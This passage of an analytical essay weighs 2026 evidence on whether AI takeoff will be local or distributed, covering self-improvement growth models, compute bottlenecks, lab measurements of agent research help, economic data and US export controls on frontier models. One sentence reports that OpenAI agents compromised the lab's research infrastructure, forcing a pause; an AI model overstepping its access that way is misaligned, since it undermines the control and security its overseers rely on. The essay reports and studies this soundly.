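The labs have similar amounts of compute and leads of only a few months, but a lab whose AI did much of its research could pull further ahead. If better AI does better research, which leads to still better AI, a lab with a three-month head start might use it to make more progress than its rivals made in the previous ten years. A takeoff counts as local on the recursivity test only if one project's AI makes more than half of the progress that the project uses and the project's lead grows as a result.

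### More than one improvement from each improvement

Yudkowsky introduced the problem by analogy to a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. For AI, k is the number of further improvements each improvement produces.

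If k is well below 1, the easy discoveries run out and self-improvement stalls. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, but each AI contributes only a tiny part of the total. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If k is far above 1, the first AI to reach that level may pull far ahead of all others.

The speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor at a k of 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that come out late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

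AI research has a slow feedback loop and a fast one. In the slow loop, a better model earns money that pays for more chips, which take months or years to arrive. This loop is clearly working, since Anthropic's revenue now pays for its compute. A sudden takeoff would need the fast loop, in which better models help improve the software, which can run immediately on the chips a lab already has.

### A growth model of the software loop

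Let A be software efficiency, the amount of work that a lab's AI can do on a given set of chips. Let R be research effort. Economists who study the question mostly use some version of this equation:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find improvements once the easy ones are gone.

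Human researchers can keep A growing steadily only if R keeps rising. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with A gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of total research effort produces λ/β doublings of efficiency, so this ratio corresponds to k. Growth speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table uses invented exponents and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

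| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 7% longer | 7.0 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | The same | 5.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 19% shorter | 2.3 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. A ratio of 1.2 gets there about 15 months sooner than a ratio of 1, which is far from the takeoff of weeks or hours that Yudkowsky had in mind. Acceleration starts slowly when the ratio is just above 1, although people often treat 1 as the threshold for an explosion.

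### Estimates of the ratio

If efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, λ/β is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while frontier labs' staff grew about 2.4-fold. The corresponding logarithmic growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, which give a λ/β of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

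Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. Two come from Forethought, a research group that helped popularise the idea of a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration that needs no new chips. In 2025, its researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated 1.2 from computer vision data, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Other researchers have found 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. Most of these ranges include 1, so the data don't establish whether the ratio for AI research is above or below 1.

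The answer depends heavily on which efficiency gains one counts. The fastest of the four estimates Tadepalli pooled, based on the falling prices of open-weight models, would give a ratio of 1.36 by itself. The slowest would give 0.10, because it leaves out methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from such methods, a lab with a fixed set of chips couldn't expect software to keep improving as fast as it has.

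Counting only staff as research effort also makes the ratio look higher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts compute as well and assumes that research inputs tripled each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's 1.07 falls to 0.84.

In Tadepalli's own model, some research tasks still need people, and those tasks eventually hold back progress unless AI takes them over quickly enough. Since 2023, the length of task that the best models succeed at half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work.

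In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, AI took over tasks fast enough in 85 per cent of cases. Efficiency grew fast enough in 56 per cent, and both conditions held in 49 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. It may well be too high, because the model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

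### Research also needs experiments

A thousand brilliant researchers with one chip would spend most of their time waiting for it. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. At zero, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions. If research labour L and compute K have equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, output is:

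1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K)

With labour (L) and compute (K) both at 1, output is 1. Ten times the labour on the same compute raises output to 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8, and even unlimited labour raises it only to 2.

The last column of the table shows what would make growth explosive on fixed chips if AI could replace human researchers completely. It follows from conditions in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

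| Elasticity | Output from ten times the labour | Most that labour alone could give | Needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | Ideas get easier to find |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | Ideas get easier to find |
| 1 | 3.2 | No limit | λ/β above 2 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No limit | λ/β above 1 |

If the elasticity is 1, none of the central estimates above is high enough. If it is below 1, research would have to speed up even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

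Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips got cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the labs bought far more compute per employee. That response implied an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. But a useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as the latest model, and models grew enormously over the period. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of such experiments a lab could run, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

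The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Neither result is reliable, because the study has only 27 yearly observations and no data on research compute. It assumes instead that each lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The second method therefore treats the number of experiments a lab could run as constant, although that number is one of the inputs being studied. Cunningham and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

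The 2026 papers work around the problem without solving it. Tadepalli takes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks from an Epoch AI economic model. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on labour and compute inconclusive. They suggest that labs give teams random amounts of each, or at least ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

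Even a strict compute bottleneck would allow a useful speed-up, and the labs' compute isn't fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 0.5, four times the compute alone gives 1.6 times the output, and ten times the labour alone gives 1.8 times. Making both increases together gives 5.7 times. AI researchers would then be most useful to labs that already have huge numbers of chips, which gives the large labs an advantage over everyone else but not over each other.

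### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the elasticity by working with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising software efficiency 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. They take the return to research to be about 1, because methods improved and research inputs grew at about the same rate, threefold a year. The acceleration can then sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent, more productive.

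To see how close Anthropic was, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which its engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain was probably near zero in early 2025, and Claude's score rose 16 points between then and the survey, so each point added about 9 per cent to productivity (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added about 4 per cent.

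But the threshold is also uncertain. The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that methods improve tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would be enough. The gain per point is probably rising too, because one more point of ability mattered little to researchers when models could barely write a working program.

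Even then, the acceleration might not last or spread to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and then runs into a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which studied the coding agents its researchers use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but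 at only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines real tasks that researchers handed to agents, rather than benchmark questions. Another AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Someone stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

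Researchers choose which tasks to hand over to AI and keep most of the planning, so the 46 per cent figure is not the share of research that AI now does. Even if AI did 46 per cent of all the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent, so research could go at most 1.85 times as fast. In practice the speedup would be smaller, because someone also has to describe each task and check the result.

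Lines of code are an even worse measure of research speed. Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in a LessWrong post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as much agent work in November as in July and changed about eight times as many lines of code. The number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Larger experiments or a shortage of chips could explain this, so it doesn't show that agents are useless. But research is unlikely to be going eight times as fast if researchers are testing about as many ideas as before.

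OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as such measures. In August, experiments per researcher were at their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the lab also had far more compute by then, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

Agents can also slow research down. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that some of its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips used for experiments with its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers moved most of that compute to other models.

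METR tried to measure overall progress at Anthropic directly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

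This is better evidence than counts of tasks or code because it is based on what the finished models can do, but Anthropic's redactions keep outsiders from checking most of it. The curve can also be interpreted in different ways. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the data fit about as well if Anthropic got a one-time jump from its larger Mythos models and then improved 1.6 times as fast.

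If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused between half and all of the increase, AI accounts for 25 to 50 per cent of the company's current progress. If the pace tripled, which is the top of METR's estimated range, the share would be 33 to 67 per cent. Anthropic is therefore probably below the threshold of one half, though not by a wide margin.

### Choosing the right experiment

An AI that picked better experiments would ease the compute bottleneck, because the lab would learn more from the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that compared Claude's AI research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

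If better decisions let a lab learn twice as much from each experiment, the effect would be like doubling its chips. In the earlier example with ten times the labour, output would rise to 3.3 times the original instead of 1.8 times. But a win rate of 64 per cent doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save.

Models still do worse at other kinds of judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports fast gains that are getting harder to measure. But when METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI, they found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Stewart reports a similar result, "not yet", from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether frontier models can automate AI research.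 One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, as Newsroom America explains, is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is when a lab chooses a new research direction.

### Is any lab an UberTool?

Unlike Hanson's imaginary UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself, real labs usually sell theirs within a few months. They can use new models internally before customers get them, as The Rundown AI points out, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard for customers and would lose billions of dollars in revenue if they stopped selling them.

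OpenAI's internal use is large but well short of UberTool's. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. If 2,000 researchers averaged $10,000 each working day, they would use about $5 billion of AI a year, about an eighth of what OpenAI sells to customers.

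The trend in the share of compute a lab gives its own agents matters more than the current share. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A lab that gave each new batch of chips to its own agents while sales stayed flat could become more like UberTool without announcing it.

### When several labs speed up together

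Whether a shared acceleration widens the gap between labs depends on what triggers it. Suppose two labs follow the same path three months apart, and each speeds up only when its own AI reaches a certain level. The follower stays three months behind, but that lead represents more and more progress. If efficiency doubles every six months, the leader is 1.4 times as efficient as the follower. If it doubles every month, the leader is 8 times as efficient, and if it doubles every week, more than 8,000 times. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that labs with small differences in skill could end up with large differences in power.

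If the leader sells its best agent, or the follower quickly copies it, both labs speed up on the same date. The follower then catches up sooner than it otherwise would, so a shared acceleration could produce a distributed takeoff.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic matched three leading OpenAI models in turn, taking less time with each, which fits the second case, but Google didn't keep speeding up. OpenAI and Anthropic both report heavy use of agents, and both sell agents to the public, so even a trailing lab can rent much of the leader's AI labour. But it can't rent the leader's unreleased model, and it may not have the chips to run the experiments the agents suggest.

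The best score on the recursivity test for now is "neither local nor distributed". AI is clearly speeding up research at two or more large labs, but no lab seems to be getting most of its progress from its own AI while its lead grows. The result isn't quite distributed because an organisation without a large cluster gains much less from using the same agents.

This score could change faster than the others. Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic's best internal model gained 30 points on the index while OpenAI's gained 15, even though compute and staff grew at similar rates at both labs. That would be strong evidence for a local takeoff, even if both labs' agents wrote ten times as much code as the year before.

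## Whether growth is spread across the economy

Even if AI research speeds up inside the labs, the effects must also spread beyond them for Hanson's picture to hold. He expected the whole economy to grow much faster, a great many firms to use AI, and most of the gains to go to people outside the labs that build it. Published economic figures now allow a rough check of all three predictions.

### Hanson's growth modes

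In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. He added the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared to get a third speed-up to compare.

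| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period | Next doubling time if that speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Unknown | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150-fold | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250-fold | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140-fold | 2.3 weeks |

The last column divides the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each past speed-up. For example, a further 144-fold speed-up would cut it to 2.3 weeks. The world economy was actually doubling about every 15 years. Hanson's explanation was that the shift from farming to industry was still under way.

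He also estimated how abrupt each shift was. If x and y are what the old and new economies would produce separately, he took total output to be:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

In Hanson's model, the new economy replaces the old one suddenly when the parameter a is large, but the two help each other and growth speeds up gradually when a is close to zero. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the shift to farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for the shift to industry, which made farms more productive and hired the workers farms no longer needed. A slow shift like the industrial one fits a distributed takeoff better because it gives other firms and countries time to join in.

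Ten years later, Hanson presented the idea to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He named human-level machine intelligence as a technology that could cause the next shift. In the passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, he wrote that growth might speed up 60- to 250-fold, with output doubling every week to month.

Three speed-ups are very few to extrapolate from, and one of them concerns brains rather than economies. The close agreement in the table also depends on the choice of curve. Hanson fitted a simpler one, a sum of four exponentials, almost as well (an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7), and it gave next doubling times from under three weeks to four years. His dates for the next shift were less reliable still. One reading of his preferred curve implied that it should have come in 1976 or 1996, and others put it between 2067 and 2120.

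The ancient figures are poor too, because they rest on guesses about population. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that complex mathematics might give no more insight than a verbal argument. It also isn't clear that growth came in separate steps. *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output since the year 0 that took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. That looks more like continuous acceleration, except that the two most recent doublings took 20 years and then more than 20. But a curve of continuous acceleration fitted Hanson's data poorly, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinite output in 2004.

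Hanson didn't claim much certainty. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He also complained on Overcoming Bias that the magazine had printed "I expect" where he had written "may" in his last draft.

The curves describe only total output, so they don't show who would receive the extra. World output could double every two weeks even if a single project did all the growing. Hanson argues separately for sharing, on the grounds that the first farmers and industrialists couldn't keep what they knew to themselves.

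### Output and productivity so far

The United States has most of the world's AI compute, so faster growth should probably appear there early. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the second. The average since 1947 is 3.1 per cent, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

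A single good quarter means little, though. Growth was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*) and about 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The four quarters average 2.2 per cent, which is below normal. The forecasts in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) have growth slowing to 2.9 per cent in the current quarter. At 2.2 per cent a year, output takes 32 years to double. A distributed result on this test requires world output to double in under five years, or growth of about 15 per cent a year.

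AI accounts for a good part of growth, but estimates vary enormously. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution for the whole year at close to zero, according to Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year*.

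Much of the disagreement is about how to treat imports. When an American company buys a server from Taiwan, the purchase adds to GDP as investment, but the import subtracts the same amount. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley (2026) finds that technology investment, on the broadest definition, made up 50.2 per cent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Counting only computers, software and data centres, and subtracting net imports, reduces the share to 36 per cent. Knightley settles on about a third, of which data centre buildings are a small part.

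The effect of imports also varies by quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports estimates by Federal Reserve economists that AI investment added 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025, but imports offset 0.61 points of that. In the next quarter, AI added 0.73 points after imports, when total growth was 2.1%.

The imports subtracted from American growth are sales for foreign chip and memory makers, which is some evidence for Hanson's view that a winner's suppliers share the gains. But these figures all measure what companies spend to build AI rather than what AI produces. Building a data centre adds to that year's GDP even if the centre later stands idle.

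The data centre building boom may also be holding back other industries instead of spreading growth to them. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that data centres are drawing construction workers away from other projects and driving up computer prices, which had fallen for decades. Investment in other kinds of buildings has been falling since the start of 2025.

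Productivity, or output per hour of work, is better evidence of what AI does once companies use it. In the third quarter it rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the whole year it rose 2.4 per cent. Since late 2019 it has risen by an average of 2.3 per cent a year, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2 per cent average since 1947.

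It is also doubtful that AI caused the improvement. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If AI were responsible, productivity should be pulling ahead in the industries that can use it most, such as information, finance and professional services. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve study by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), found that productivity did seem to grow faster in those industries, but that the trends hadn't changed much over time.

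AI has raised productivity in experiments but not yet in economy-wide statistics, possibly because experiments measure single tasks. A programmer who writes code 10 per cent faster doesn't make the company 10 per cent more productive if the code then waits for someone to review it. Earlier general-purpose technologies also took years to raise measured productivity, so AI may still raise it.

### Many users, little change

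The second prediction, wide adoption, has been much more accurate. More than a billion people use AI. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans, and 37 per cent of American workers, had used generative AI by August 2025. Businesses have been slower to adopt it. About a quarter use AI, according to the Census Bureau's survey, though the share is rising and tends to be higher among large firms.

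Soto and colleagues point out that most of that use is shallow. The Census survey counts a firm as a user if it used AI at all in the previous two weeks, so a firm that asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as one that rebuilt its accounts department with AI. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, even though the models had improved a great deal.

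AI could be useful to these companies even though their profits are flat. If every law firm in a city can draft contracts at half the cost, competition may force them to lower their fees, so their clients benefit and no firm reports a higher profit. But if this were happening on a large scale, productivity should be rising faster than it is.

Adoption is also weak evidence about whether a takeoff is local, because one lab could sell to the whole world and still be the only lab that matters. We also need to know who keeps the gains.

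### Who keeps the gains

The table combines figures for the labs and their suppliers with rough estimates for users. The amounts measure different things, so they shouldn't be added up.

| Who receives it | Rough amount a year | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $108 billion | Revenue at recent rates |
| Companies that supply their compute | $90 billion | What the two labs spend on it |
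| Makers of chips and other equipment | $800 billion | Four-fifths of the industry's capital expenditure |
| American users at work | $65 billion to $300 billion | One year's extra output, if AI caused it |
| People who use AI for free | $120 billion | What a billion users would gain at $10 a month each |

The estimate for users at work comes from the productivity figures. Productivity growth of 2.4 per cent is 0.2 points above the average since 1947 and 0.9 points above the previous business cycle. American output is about $33 trillion a year, so those differences are worth roughly $65 billion and $300 billion. The true figure could easily be lower, because AI probably didn't cause the whole difference. The $10 a month for free users is an assumption. Knightley cites bank data showing that only 2 to 3 per cent of American households pay for AI, so free users are numerous, and GDP leaves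 out most of what they gain.

The labs pay about 83 cents of each dollar of revenue to their compute suppliers, so they keep little of it. Equipment makers receive far more than anyone else. But most of the $800 billion comes from companies and investors who hope to earn it back later, so it doesn't show that AI already creates that much value.

Users benefit as AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of ability has fallen about 13-fold a year, so a job that needs $100 of AI today should cost about $8 in a year and 60 cents in two. A customer who would still pay $100 for it keeps the difference. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, because customers bought newer, stronger models and used them much more. Labs seem to earn most of their money from abilities that are only months old, and users seem to get most of the value after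 that, once competition has lowered prices.

The gains could stop spreading if one lab pulled far ahead. The leader's costs might keep falling 13-fold a year, but without a close rival it would have little reason to lower its prices to match. If prices stopped falling while costs kept falling, that would be an early sign that the gains were no longer spreading.

Income data seem less encouraging. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Baker calculates that total wages rose only 0.6 per cent in a year, adjusted for inflation, and thinks that richer households are spending their gains from shares. Knightley estimates that those gains add about $144 billion a year to consumer spending. The richest fifth of households by income own 72 per cent of American wealth, so rising share prices help them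 most.

AI can't explain much of the fall in workers' share of national income. According to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), the share was 66.2 per cent in late 1960 and had mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. A low share also wouldn't contradict Hanson, whose 2008 article, as quoted in a comment on Overcoming Bias, predicted that wages would fall too low for most humans to live on. Hanson used shared growth to mean that many firms and owners would gain together, which is compatible with severe inequality between owners and people who only work.

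### Decisions that move to headquarters

Widely used AI may still concentrate power by changing who makes decisions. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, such as a shopkeeper who knows what the neighbours like. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data that a company can send anywhere, and by letting headquarters process far more of that data.

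Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's efforts become more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α the fraction of that value the manager could produce alone. When managers can't pass on what they know, it is better for them to own their cafés. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership produces more whenever:

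λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could produce a fifth of the value alone, coordination has to make each manager's efforts more than 1.6 times as valuable. In a chain with N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and the same α, λ has to be above 4.8 for central control to be worthwhile if headquarters can follow 25 cafés, but only above 1.2 if it can follow all 100. AI that raises K, the number of sites headquarters can follow, therefore makes central control worthwhile in many more businesses.

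In the 1980s, long before chatbots, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that favor local decisions. AI may handle rare situations badly, distant controllers may react too slowly, the law may require a human decision, and headquarters' knowledge may become easy to send to the branches.

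One reply, from Matthew Barnett, is that customers still direct what the systems do. When a café chain takes decisions away from its managers, the chain's headquarters makes them instead, not Anthropic or OpenAI, and an economy with thousands of powerful headquarters is still far from a local takeoff. A company that dislikes one lab's model can also switch to a rival that is only a few months behind.

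The reply gets weaker as customers delegate more. Someone who asks a model to translate a letter can choose another translator tomorrow, but a retail chain that lets a model set prices, order stock and plan shifts for years may have nobody left who could do the work or notice that the model was doing it badly. Customers would formally be in charge, but the lab that trained the model would increasingly influence their decisions. If they all used the same lab, the two kinds of centralisation would combine.

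### Why slow growth doesn't favour a single project

The growth test has no clear result yet. World growth hasn't sped up enough to count as either "distributed" or "neither". A "local" result should require a project large enough to visibly change world output by itself. Anthropic's growth could meet a literal reading of "local", because its revenue multiplied while the rest of the world grew at about its old rate. But that revenue is still less than 0.1 per cent of world output, and young companies often grow that fast from a small base.

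Hanson's prediction of faster growth has therefore failed so far, but this is weak evidence against him under his own model. He simulated a new growth mode that first becomes noticeable in 2041. Growth is less than 0.4 per cent faster than before in 2040 and only 6 per cent faster in 2041, for example 5.0 per cent instead of 4.7, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

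A simple calculation with today's figures gives much the same result. Generative AI earns a little under $200 billion a year, or about 0.2 per cent of world output. If that income tripled every year and all of it were new output, it would add only about 0.4 percentage points to world growth in the first year, then 1.2, then 3.6. But as Hanson noted, most sectors that grow this fast slow down before they change the whole economy.

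Slow growth gives Yudkowsky's view little support either. His view is compatible with an ordinary economy until one project takes off, but an ordinary economy is also compatible with no takeoff at all. Suppose the chance of seeing growth as slow as today's is 95 per cent if the takeoff will be local and 80 per cent if it will be distributed. Someone who thought the two equally likely should then raise the chance of a local takeoff from 50 to about 54 per cent. To raise it much further, they would need evidence that a particular lab was getting ahead and keeping its gains.

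## How governments or agreements could merge or restrain the labs

In November 2008 Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, expected that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would nationalise brain emulation rather than leave it to a private firm. He argued that human owners can stay rich in a world of emulations only if the emulations obey them, but obedient emulations could also help a state disarm its rivals. A government therefore gains more from seizing the technology when it is easier to control.

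If Shulman was right, the number of projects in a takeoff is partly a political choice. Hanson replied that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so a government that seizes a firm to win a race may start that race. He thought governments were bad at guessing which technology races they could win and overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of being second. If the US government merged the American labs, the Chinese government would have a strong reason to merge its own, and the world would have two projects rather than one.

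### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which labs would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including any on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest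 AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

The government didn't publish the letter. Anthropic said officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safety controls, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A Commerce official later told a House committee that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for this use of export law and reported doubts about whether the law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

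Before the end of the month, the department let Anthropic supply the models to specific trusted partners. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, according to DW. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

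So a frontier lab is much less independent than its size suggests. SpaceX must give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking back its computers, but a letter from one cabinet secretary took Anthropic's best models off the market the same day.

But the letter covered exports and foreign users, which matter less in a takeoff than a lab's internal research. On Mayer Brown's description, Anthropic's American staff could keep using the models and training their successors. Such an order could even make a lab more like Hanson's UberTool, because a lab that can't sell its best model has more chips free to run it for its own research. To stop a takeoff inside a lab, officials would have to restrict training or internal use, and they would first have to know what the lab was doing. Giving them access to a model 30 days before release is too late if the lab's researchers have already had it for months.

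The episode is also only weak evidence for Shulman's prediction, because officials were worried about misuse, not about one firm outgrowing the world, and they gave the models back within three weeks.

A government can also change which lab leads by acting against only one. In February, the administration had already barred federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, in a dispute that Leodex's *Trump administration freezes Anthropic's frontier AI models over export controls* attributes to Anthropic's refusal to allow some military uses. If the June controls had lasted a year and covered Anthropic's research, OpenAI would probably have taken a clear lead without discovering anything new.

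### Ways to end up with fewer projects

A government could nationalise one lab, merge several into a national project, let labs merge on their own, or set licensing terms that only the largest can meet.

The US government hasn't taken over any of the five labs, but several people have proposed something close to it. Ufberg's *What AI nationalization could really look like* describes a plan that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June. A one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies would give a public fund voting shares and seats on their boards. An August essay, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), proposes nationalizing the two companies only if they fail to raise money from investors. Anthropic made a record share offering in November, so it doesn't meet that condition, at least for now.

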